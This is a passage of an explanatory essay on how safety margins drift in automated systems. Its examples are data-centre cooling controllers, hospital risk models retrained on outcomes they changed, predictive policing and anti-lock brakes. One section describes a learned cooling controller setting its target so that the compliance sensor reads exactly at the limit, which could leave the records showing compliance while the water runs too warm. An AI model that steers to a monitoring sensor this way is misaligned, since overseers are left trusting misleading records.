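If every extra degree of air temperature saves some energy, an optimiser that minimises energy use will raise the temperature to its limit. Engineers call a limit that determines the optimum an active constraint. With two settings, such as temperature and airflow, the optimum may be at the corner where two limits meet. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* says that the optimum is generally at such a corner in chemical plants.

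Some settings have a best value well inside their limits. Cooling towers use more power to produce colder water, but the colder water lets the chillers use less. BCOOLER saved energy by balancing tower power against chiller power, often with colder water than the old program chose. An operator at Google admired the AI system there for making unusually cold water in winter.

A controller that minimises PUE could run the room warmer than one that minimises the building's total energy use, because warmer air can make the fans inside servers work harder and their electricity counts as computing energy in PUE.

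Luo and colleagues saw BCOOLER push against a limit. At times it aimed to supply water as warm as the 45°F limit allowed. The main sensor, which was used to check compliance, read 2°F lower than a sensor inside the chiller. BCOOLER therefore set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor read 45°F. If the main sensor was accurate, the controller had corrected for a faulty chiller sensor, but if it was reading low, the water was 2°F too warm while the records showed full compliance.

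### How back-off can shrink

A plant whose target is set exactly at a limit will cross it at the first unfavourable disturbance. Engineers therefore set the target some distance inside the limit. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) defines this back-off as the distance between the actual steady operating point and the theoretical best one. The back-off gives up some of the achievable profit, so there is always a reason to reduce it. The right amount depends on the expected disturbances, how the plant responds to them, and how well the controller corrects them.

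In a hypothetical data centre with a 27°C limit, the controller sets its target below the limit by a back-off of three times the estimated standard deviation of the temperature. The estimate is initially 0.5°C, so the back-off is 1.5°C and the target is 25.5°C. During a season of mild weather and steady server loads, the estimate falls to 0.2°C, so the back-off shrinks to 0.6°C and the target rises to 26.4°C. A disturbance that adds 1°C then takes the temperature to 27.4°C, which is over the limit. Before the mild season, it would have reached only 26.5°C.

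If the old variation returns before the estimate catches up, and the temperatures follow a normal distribution, the share of readings above the limit rises from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 9. The safety rule stayed at three standard deviations, and nobody decided to accept more risk. This is a simple form of machine-driven drift, and it resembles normalization of deviance because a period without trouble leads to a smaller margin.

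The safeguards on Google's system might not catch it, because they check whether an action breaks a limit, and a target of 26.4°C does not. An operator would need to monitor the back-off, or at least see a record of the target over time.

BCOOLER's margin also changes, because it depends on how much the predictions of its ten networks differ. As the networks train on more data from similar conditions, their predictions tend to converge, so the margin may shrink. The predictions would probably diverge again in unfamiliar weather, widening the margin when that is needed. The rule in the example has no such protection. But the ten predictions can also agree and all be wrong, especially about an event that the networks' inputs give no sign of, such as a pump failure. Luo and colleagues do not report how the margin changed during the trials, but they do report that savings grew over time, and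 suggest better models, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons.

A designer can fairly easily stop the back-off from shrinking too far, either by setting a minimum or by basing it on the largest plausible disturbance instead of recent variation. Both methods give up some savings in calm periods, and someone has to decide how large a disturbance is plausible.

Testing a controller before deployment helps less if the controller keeps retraining, because the results apply only to the version tested. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a "shadow mode", in which a controller receives live data and its decisions are logged but not carried out. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes evaluating controllers before deployment on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular site. Such tests could expose a bad controller before it does any harm, but a controller that retrains daily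 would need fresh tests every day.

### Hard constraints, penalties and average limits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise reward, for example by using less energy. Designers can add safety limits in several ways that allow quite different behaviour.

A hard constraint forbids any violation. It works well for settings, which the controller chooses itself, but less well for temperatures, because the controller can forbid only the actions that it predicts will break the limit. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee a hard constraint on future readings. Too many hard constraints can also leave no permitted action. When this happened, as it did several times in their trials, they worked with the plant's engineers to find and fix the conflicting constraints. They also relaxed some constraints after noticing that the old program was taking actions forbidden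 to BCOOLER. These human decisions had sensible reasons, but they show that a limit can move as well as the operating point.

A penalty subtracts something from the reward when the temperature is too high, so the controller may break the limit if it saves enough energy by doing so. Zhan and colleagues used a smooth penalty that begins below the limit:

penalty = weight × ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

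In a simplified case with one sensor and a constant saving per degree, the best temperature is where the added penalty per degree equals the saving, which is ln(weight ÷ saving − 1) degrees below the limit.

| Weight ÷ saving per degree | Best temperature |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2°C below the limit |
| 5 | 1.4°C below |
| 2 | At the limit |
| 1.5 | 0.7°C above |

A heavy penalty therefore creates its own back-off, which may help explain why the data centre in China stayed cool. But if a designer measures the saving in money and the price of electricity doubles, the first row becomes the second, and the target moves 0.8°C closer to the limit even though the limit and the weight are unchanged. Luo and colleagues avoided penalties because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values. A building manager can easily recognise an unacceptable temperature but may not know how many kilowatt-hours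 avoiding it is worth.

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a limit on the average penalty instead. The controller maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of a safety penalty within a budget. If each reading above 27°C adds one unit and the budget is 1 per cent of readings, the data centre may spend about 88 hours a year above 27°C. Those hours could be scattered minutes or one episode of more than three days, and a reading of 40°C counts the same as one of 27.1°C. Counting degrees above 27°C would give hotter readings more weight, but a long safe period could still offset a rare, severe overheating.

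Meeting a temperature limit only on average may be acceptable for comfort in an office, where a warm afternoon does little harm. It is unsuitable for equipment that a single hot hour can destroy, just as average tracking error is a poor guide to the worst burst in an adaptive loop. No method removes the need to predict disturbances. In experiments on a small test room, Zhan and colleagues found that two rival learning methods saved energy but repeatedly broke a 22°C limit.

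### Power grids that drift without learning

A system can approach its limits without a learning controller, as Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues showed with computer models of power grids that they developed from the early 2000s. If a transmission line carries 60 per cent of its capacity and demand grows by 2 per cent a year, the line will carry about 89 per cent after 20 years unless someone upgrades it.

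In the model, demand grows slowly while daily loads vary and lines occasionally fail at random. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers make few upgrades and growing demand uses up that capacity. When the grid is heavily loaded, frequent blackouts prompt many upgrades, and the load falls relative to capacity. Together, growing demand and upgrades keep the grid near a critical loading, the level at which the risk of large blackouts rises sharply.

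In both the model and North American records, very large blackouts are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The model also suggests that preventing small blackouts can sometimes make large ones more frequent, because small failures prompt upgrades that leave the grid less heavily loaded. These results don't prove that real grids sit at a critical point, since other processes can produce a similar pattern of blackout sizes and utilities also add capacity before anything fails.

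Donnellan and colleagues report that the average typical power draw of a data-centre server rack rose from 9 kilowatts in 2025 to more than 11 in 2026. Most of the rise came from a few new, very dense sites, and without them the average rose from 7.5 to 7.8. If an existing site gains hotter racks but no extra cooling, its margin can shrink even though its controller behaves as before. Anyone who finds a shrinking margin should therefore check whether demand has grown before blaming updates to the controller.

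### Can a precise controller safely run closer?

Control engineers reasonably argue that back-off can shrink safely if the controller keeps the temperature steadier. If better control really reduces the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 0.2°C, a target of 26.4°C is three standard deviations below the limit, just as 25.5°C was before. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) apply this principle by choosing the target and the controller to minimise variation in the quantities that lie near their limits. Zhan and colleagues also found that their controller kept the temperature of the air leaving the servers within a narrower range than the standard controllers did.

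The reply is correct when the controller itself reduces the variation, but in the worked example the variation fell because the season was calm. Recent temperature records look much the same in both cases, so engineers would need to compare the controllers under similar disturbances, as the BCOOLER trials did by running them on alternating days.

Precise control also helps less when equipment fails. If the cooling stops and the air warms by 0.3°C a minute, a back-off of 1.5°C gives staff or backup equipment five minutes before the air reaches the limit, while a back-off of 0.6°C gives them two. Sensor error also makes the actual distance to the limit uncertain. The 2°F disagreement between BCOOLER's sensors is about 1.1°C, nearly twice the smaller back-off.

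The temperature limits in these systems are probably well below dangerous levels. Zhan and colleagues used a limit of 25°C in the commercial data centre, while Meta allows up to about 30°C. Brief excursions to 27.4°C would probably not destroy servers in either place. The limits are closer to Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary than to the safety boundary, so a precise controller has some room for error as long as people do not also keep moving the limits outward.

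No published account of these deployments reports an outage or equipment damage caused by the learned controller. Vigilent, a developer that has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage, and credits safeguards that switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). This is a vendor's claim in an industry that publishes few case studies, but it is plausible because full cooling, though expensive, is usually a safe fallback. The recorded problems are milder. BCOOLER and its predecessor both sometimes broke sensor limits, and the Chinese test room overheated. A learned cooling controller that gradually uses up its own back-off until a disturbance causes harm remains a theoretical risk. Testing for it would require operators to publish how far temperatures stayed from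 their limits over several years, alongside the energy savings.

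## Hospital risk models retrained on outcomes they changed

When a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient early, nobody can observe how the patient would have done without the treatment. If the patient recovers, the medical record shows alarming test results followed by a good outcome. If engineers retrain the model on enough of these records, it will rate similar patients as low risk.

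Suppose 40 per cent of patients with a certain pattern of test results deteriorate without early treatment, and early treatment reduces this to 20 per cent. The model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is 30 per cent or more. Assume for simplicity that staff treat these patients early only if the alarm sounds, and that engineers retrain the model every year on the previous year's records.

| Model version | Predicted risk | Alarm? | Patients who deteriorate |
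|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Second | 20% | No | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Fourth | 20% | No | 40% |

If 1,000 such patients arrive each year, 200 deteriorate in the years with alarms and 400 in the years without. Using the first version throughout would have kept the number at 200. Retraining on all past records instead of only the latest year's does not help much, because the estimate eventually hovers around 30 per cent and the model still flags these patients only about half the time.

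The second version's prediction matches its training data, in which 20 per cent of these patients deteriorated. But that is the risk with early treatment, and staff need to know the risk without it to decide whom to treat. Testing the new version on other records from the same year would not reveal the mistake, because staff treated those patients too.

The drift is partly machine-driven, because somebody approved the retraining but nobody decided to stop treating these patients. It is also more abrupt than Rasmussen's migration, since one update removes the protection completely. A hospital committee could make the same mistake by cutting a prevention programme because so few of its patients fell ill, but someone would probably remember that those patients had been in the programme.

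### Direct and hidden feedback loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) distinguishes direct feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. The yearly retraining above is a direct loop. Hidden loops are harder to find because the team running one system may not know about the other.

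In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated both kinds using records of about 130,000 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York. The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023.

For the direct loop, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and "deployed" it in the next. They then changed the recorded outcome to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if the alert had saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

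After each retraining, the researchers reset the alarm threshold so that the model still caught 90 per cent of deaths, so the damage appeared as false alarms rather than missed patients. Even when alerts saved only 5 per cent of correctly flagged patients, one retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 44 to 27 per cent. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. HealthDay (2023) reports that in the published version, the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining.

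The few patients saved by alerts may not account for all of the damage to the model. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect patients whom the model rated as safe, and that 1 per cent of those who would otherwise have survived would die as a result. If about a tenth of all patients die, alerts save four or five out of every 1,000 patients and neglect kills about four. The deaths from neglect could be especially harmful to the model because these patients looked healthy, so catching 90 per cent of deaths would require a much lower threshold. This would also help explain why the results got only moderately worse when alerts saved 50 per cent of flagged patients instead of 5. Average specificity over all the rounds was 60 per cent with no intervention, 48 per cent when alerts saved 5 per cent of flagged patients and 41 per cent when they saved 50 per cent.

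To test the hidden loop, Vaid and colleagues first deployed a model that predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, which changed the records they then used to train a new mortality model. The new model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, and its developers would have had no reason to suspect the kidney model.

They also ran the two models side by side. When staff act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. When staff acted on 10 per cent of alerts, 141 of 23,053 mortality predictions became invalid; at 75 per cent, 6,962 did. These figures probably overstate the problem because the simulation treated any action on one prediction as invalidating the other, although many treatments would hardly affect the second risk. But they illustrate how two models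 that share no code become more tightly coupled as staff rely on them more, a change that Perrow's chart would not show.

### When a prediction makes itself true

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it describes. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent. The model predicts a 9 per cent chance for one group of transplant patients, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. Unlike the loop in the first example, which involved an alarm, this one does not reverse itself, because no patient in the group ever gets the treatment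 that might prove the model wrong.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with 31,269 intensive care stays. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, doctors switched to palliative care and the patient died. They recorded these deaths and retrained the model. The false positive rate, the share of survivors who the model wrongly predicted would die, started at 20 per cent and rose with each update.

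The AUC, which hospitals often use to judge a model's accuracy, did not always reveal this. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. In one of the simulated models, the AUC hardly changed while the false positive rate climbed, because the updates raised everyone's predicted risk but left the ranking much the same. Adam and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in the share of deaths that the model predicts correctly, even though this would normally look like an improvement.

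They describe their study as a worst case because doctors in the main simulations followed every prediction. The false positive rate grew more slowly when simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Vaid and colleagues considered the assumed levels of neglect and obedience unrealistic. That criticism is fair, but their own simulation shows that a much weaker feedback loop might still do damage.

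### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues develop a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

The hospital alarm has no stable version. Any prediction of 30 per cent or more leads to an actual rate of 20, and any lower prediction leads to 40. But suppose that staff have no fixed threshold and simply give more care to patients with higher predicted risks, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by s points. Then:

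next prediction = 40 − s × present prediction

If s is 0.5, successive predictions are 40, 20, 30, 25 and 27.5 per cent, and they settle at about 26.7 per cent. If s is 1, they alternate between 40 and 0 per cent indefinitely.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, and β limits how quickly that function's slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example with graded care and squared error, γ equals β and ε equals s, so the condition becomes s < 1. A sharp alarm threshold violates the condition, because moving a prediction from just under 30 per cent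 to just over it changes the actual risk by 20 percentage points.

Hospitals could therefore make retraining more stable by replacing alarms with graded responses, but stability does not guarantee safety. When s is 0.5, the stable model correctly predicts that 26.7 per cent of patients will deteriorate. If the hospital had kept the original prediction of 40 per cent, staff would have given more care and only 20 per cent would have deteriorated. The original model would have looked badly calibrated, and an engineer trying to improve its accuracy would have made patients worse off.

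A stable model is not necessarily accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the largest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable model must be close to the most accurate one if predictions have little influence on the data. This result is less reassuring for a hospital than for a weather forecaster, because hospitals buy risk models to influence what happens to patients.

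Minimising error is also a questionable goal when predictions affect people. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model that exaggerates has a lower error than the stable model, because the exaggeration pushes outcomes toward its predictions and makes them easier to predict. In their main illustration, a bank charges a risky applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A bank could in principle improve its accuracy this way at its customers' expense.

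### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software that decides where to send patrols based on records of past crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a single officer who visits one of two districts each day. The choice is random, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each district so far, and the officer adds any crime discovered that day to the records. If the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, a proportionate split would send about 52 per cent of patrols to the second, but in the model its share eventually approaches 100 per cent. The neglected district produces hardly any new records to correct the estimate. The same lack of excitation lets an adaptive controller's parameters drift.

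Crimes reported by residents weaken this loop but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols go to the district. If 90 per cent of patrols go there, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes those patrols discover. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol, a widely used policing program, in a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland. With the correction, patrols fluctuated around the right split. This assumes that recorded crimes reflect true crime rates, which they often do not.

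The correction works because patrols still sometimes visit both districts. It can't be used in a hospital that treats every flagged patient, because there are no untreated flagged patients to weight more heavily.

### Evidence from working hospitals

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare. There still seems to be no published case in which a hospital retrained a model on outcomes the model had improved and then measured the resulting harm. In 2025, Balcarcel and colleagues had to use hypothetical patients instead.

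There is some evidence for one link in the loop, the effect of a model's use on patient outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports preliminary results from a randomised trial suggesting that CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' records, reduced deaths by 35.6 per cent. If that holds up, outcomes recorded while the system was running would greatly understate the same patients' risk without it.

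Measured accuracy is harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 report on a model that predicts deaths after surgery, found that its AUC fell modestly in live use. Feedback might have contributed, but the original data included outpatients while the live test covered inpatients, and staff used the predictions for only some of the cases. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that accuracy can fall because the mix of patients has changed, because the model is out of date, or because the alerts are preventing the outcomes they predict. Retraining makes sense if the model is out of date, but it could undo the benefit if the alerts are preventing those outcomes.

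Updating a model can also take alerts away from patients even when there is no feedback loop. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined what happened when a model began to use laboratory results. In one experiment, alerts went to the 20 per cent of patients with the highest scores. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share who received an alert was 72 to 80 per cent lower in every racial group than when the model was retrained without the new data. Freezing the old scores did not solve the problem, because patients with laboratory results still moved ahead of those without them. Changing how the hospital filled the alert list worked better.

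The lack of documented loops is only weak reassurance, because a hospital can hardly detect one unless it records which predictions staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues complain that companies often install models in hospital record systems without this tracking.

### Remedies and the cost of withholding alerts

Recording interventions is the first step, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid urging hospitals to do so promptly. In the worked example, the record would show that 20 per cent was the rate of deterioration with early treatment. But if staff treated every flagged patient, the record could not show the current rate without early treatment. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model this record as an extra input and tried removing the affected patients from the training data, but neither method fully restored performance.

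Adam and colleagues had more success with a cruder version of the second method, which removes every new patient the model flagged, whether or not staff acted. In the worked example, the estimate for the high-risk group would then stay at 40 per cent, based on the original records, while the model continued to learn about everyone else. But the hospital would not find out if the group's untreated risk changed. If a better standard treatment had cut it to 15 per cent, for example, the alarms would be wasting staff time.

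Retraining less often does not fix the feedback loop either. If the hospital in the example retrained every five years, it would have five years of alarms followed by five years without them. Never retraining avoids this. When the loop was present in Adam and colleagues' simulation, a model trained on data up to 1997 and then frozen beat one updated every year, but without the loop the updated model was much better. Frozen models can also fail suddenly. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because the data had changed so much.

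A more direct solution is to predict each patient's risk under different treatments, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. For the high-risk group, the model would predict a 40 per cent risk without early treatment and 20 per cent with it, and staff could act on the difference. This would also help the transplant patients in the ECMO example, whose high risk of death does not mean that the treatment is useless. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* also proposes a causal framework for updating risk scores. But causal models need data on similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment. If doctors chose who received it, engineers have to assume that the records contain every important reason for the choice. This is a strong assumption, because doctors often notice things they do not record.

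Hospitals can get some of the missing comparisons without deliberately withholding alerts. If the alert threshold is 30 per cent, patients with predicted risks of 29 and 31 per cent are probably much alike, but only the second triggers an alert. Comparing patients just below and just above the threshold therefore gives an estimate of the alert's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during the study. The estimate is most reliable near the threshold and less informative about the patients at highest risk, for whom a mistake would matter most.

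Randomly withholding some alerts is the clearest way to measure untreated risk, but it can harm patients. Suppose the hospital withholds alerts for 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients. About 40 of them will deteriorate instead of 20. The hospital will learn that their untreated risk is roughly 40 per cent, give or take 10 points, which is just enough to show that they still belong above the threshold. Withholding only 50 alerts would halve the harm, but the margin of error would be about 14 points, too wide for the hospital to be sure. The 20 extra patients harmed are few compared with the 200 extra who would deteriorate if a retrained model dropped the whole group. But the hospital could also avoid that outcome by leaving the model alone, so the experiment is worthwhile only if there is good reason to think the untreated risk has changed.

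The harm may be smaller than this, because staff may notice a sick patient without an alert. Adam and colleagues raise a different objection, that doctors would lose trust in a system that randomly treated two similar patients differently.

Randomisation is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the alerts work. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. A hospital that cannot install the system everywhere at once could randomise the order of the wards, so that the comparison patients would have had to wait anyway. Once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives, withholding them becomes much harder to justify, even though the hospital still needs comparison patients without alerts to retrain the model safely.

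## Drivers and anti-lock brakes: people adapting to automation

Anti-lock brakes release and reapply a car's brakes many times a second when a wheel is about to lock. This lets the driver steer while braking and, on many surfaces, stop in a shorter distance. Without anti-lock brakes, a driver who brakes too hard on a wet road may spin or lose the ability to steer. Although the system follows a fixed rule and does not adapt to the driver, drivers may learn to use the extra safety margin to go faster or pay less attention.

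### The Munich taxis

In the early 1980s, the German researchers Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested this on taxi drivers in Munich. According to their summary, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they chose anti-lock brakes because few cars had them yet and the brakes had done well in tests. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without the brakes and collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. German insurers had found higher crash rates in cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers bought them, and random assignment guarded against that kind of bias.

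The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde describes the results in his book *Target Risk*. The company's cabs had 747 accidents in the three years. The accident rate was slightly higher for cabs with anti-lock brakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied the drivers' behaviour. They fitted accelerometers to ten cabs of each kind without telling the drivers, and found that extremely hard braking was more common in the cabs with anti-lock brakes. Observers also posed as passengers on 113 trips along the same route, without knowing which brakes each cab had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, merged less smoothly and came into conflict with other traffic more often.

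The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes helped in certain conditions.

The study is unusually well designed, but it has limits. It covered professional drivers in one city, who may have more to gain from hurrying than most drivers. The behavioural data came from later years than the main accident data, so they cannot show that the changed driving style cancelled the benefit. The number of accidents was fairly small. Even if the two groups had equal exposure and about 370 accidents each, the 95 per cent margin of error on the ratio of their accident rates would be roughly 15 per cent either way. An earlier German forecast put the benefit of anti-lock brakes at 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes, so the study could have missed a small real benefit.

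Researchers also disagree about the severity of crashes. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, writes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of *Traffic Safety and the Driver* (1991), that the crashes anti-lock brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. If so, the brakes reduced harm without reducing the number of accidents. Wilde, however, reports that severity did not depend on the brakes.

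### Risk compensation and risk homeostasis

Risk compensation means taking more risk when a situation feels safer, which offsets some of the benefit of a safety measure. In his theory of risk homeostasis, Wilde makes the much stronger claim that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. A safety device that leaves the target unchanged should therefore have no lasting effect on the accident rate. The Munich study tested this prediction.

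Wilde also reports that accidents fell considerably when the taxi company later began charging drivers part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records. This fits the theory, because the drivers now had a reason to accept less risk. But almost any theory of behaviour would predict that people take more care when accidents cost them money.

Wilde also cites countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless's debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, he argues that accidents fell at first because drivers overestimated the danger and were more cautious, and that the fall ended once they realised their mistake. This is good evidence that perceived danger affects driving, but it does not show that drivers return to a fixed target level of risk.

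Evans proposes a simple formula that allows for any amount of compensation:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes their behaviour

If f is 0, people do not react to the safety measure. If f is −1, they cancel its whole benefit, as risk homeostasis predicts. If f is below −1, the measure reduces safety.

| Change | Evidence | f |
|---|---|---|
| Laws requiring seat belts | Deaths fell about as much as expected | −0.1 to 0.2 |
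| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster but kept a larger margin against skidding | Between −1 and 0 |
| Faster-accelerating car | Drivers pulling out used 0.37 of the extra 0.50 seconds | About −0.7 |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing | Below −1 |

The range in the table is hard to reconcile with a universal target level of risk. Compensation seems to depend on whether people notice a change and can gain something from it. A faster car can save time at every junction, but few drivers think about the steel beams inside their doors. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, partly defend Wilde. They suggest that compensation may fail when people cannot adjust their behaviour in the situation itself. When their simulation allowed such adjustment, participants overcompensated for the change in risk in some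 of their driving behaviours.

A weakness of the formula is that f also includes any error in the engineers' forecast. If anti-lock brakes work less well on real roads than on a test track, f will be negative even if nobody drives differently.

Researchers have also had trouble finding the quantity that drivers supposedly hold constant. In a driving simulator, Melman found that people drove faster on wider roads, as expected, but none of the three proposed measures (experienced risk, effort and safety margin) convincingly explained how they chose their speed.

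Rasmussen used anti-lock brakes as an example of how people may use up an added safety margin, but he did not think drivers were regulating risk itself. In his account, drivers respond to how the car handles and tend to stay close to the point where they would lose control. The safety of a new design then depends on how easily a driver can recover near that point. If better brakes let drivers go faster before the car feels unstable, but drivers then lose control more suddenly, accidents could increase.

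### Crash statistics and ordinary driving

The American evidence covers many more drivers. Kahane and Dang's *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009) compared US crash records from 1995 to 2007 for similar vehicles with and without anti-lock brakes. The results for cars were mixed.

| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| All crashes | −6% |
| At-fault crashes with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads | −37% |
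| All fatal crashes | −1% (not significant) |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% |

The first two rows are evidence against full compensation. Anti-lock brakes work most often on slippery roads, where drivers had the most opportunity to offset the benefit, yet drivers with these brakes had far fewer crashes with other vehicles there. The near-zero effect on deaths looks more like risk homeostasis, but it combines fewer deaths in some kinds of crash with more in others. If drivers were simply going faster on wet roads, they should also have hit more vehicles.

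Kahane and Dang could not explain the increase in run-off-road crashes. The increase had been 28 per cent in the early 1990s, before public campaigns taught drivers to keep pressing the pedal when the brakes pulsed, so misuse may have been part of the problem. Drivers who would once have skidded straight into an obstacle may also have been able to steer around it and off the road. In simulator and test-track studies, drivers sometimes steered too much, but this rarely took them off the road. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they understood the system. It suggested that younger men might find it easier to press the pedal hard enough.

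Studies of driving style also disagree. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes a test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford with 80 drivers. Those who had practised hard braking with anti-lock brakes drove faster on wet and dry roads. Researchers at NHTSA, the US road safety agency, then measured speeds on public roads in Ohio and used number plates to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not significant.

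Mazzae and colleagues followed 12 commuters who each drove a car with anti-lock brakes for one month and an otherwise identical car without them for another. The commuters believed they were testing recording equipment. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance or lane changes, but with only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The difference from Munich may come from how much the drivers had learned about their brakes. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18 per cent of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In a staged emergency on dry road, 69 per cent of drivers did not press the pedal hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes or lock the wheels. This is a human version of the excitation problem in adaptive control, because a driver who never brakes hard learns almost nothing about what the brakes can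 do. Taxi drivers who worked through several Munich winters probably learned a lot. According to Wilde's book, the Oslo study *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) also found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is further evidence against full compensation. An earlier NHTSA evaluation found that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 per cent in cars that already had anti-lock brakes. Kahane and Dang combined this with the 9 per cent increase from anti-lock brakes and got an overall reduction of 30 per cent (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70). Drivers may eventually compensate for stability control too, but they would have to take far more risk to cancel a benefit that large.

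### Getting used to driver assistance

Driver assistance changes the driver's task throughout the journey, so people have many more chances to adapt to it than to emergency braking. A car that controls its own speed, distance and lane position still needs a driver to watch the road and take over. On an ordinary day, nothing bad happens to a driver who looks away for a few seconds.

In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT reported a four-week trial with 20 volunteers, half of whom drove a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off as when driving manually. The trial was small and did not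 measure crashes, but it followed the same people throughout, so the change is hard to attribute to careless drivers choosing the system.

Drivers also adapt to the reminders that cars often give for inattention. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot who drove with it for a month. The car monitored their attention partly by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. About half of the reminders came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Over the month, drivers learned what the sensor required and got better at responding before the warnings escalated, but this did not necessarily mean they were watching the road.

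A system that brakes reliably may still prevent more crashes than distraction causes. But the safety margin changes as drivers get used to the system, so a test with new users may be a poor guide to how the same people drive a month later.

### When the machine also learns

In co-adaptation, a person and a machine adjust to each other. Suppose a learning assistant helps a driver keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver's habits contribute h seconds to the gap and the assistant contributes m. The driver is comfortable with a total gap of 1.8 seconds, while the assistant's target is 2.2. After every trip, each corrects a tenth of the difference:

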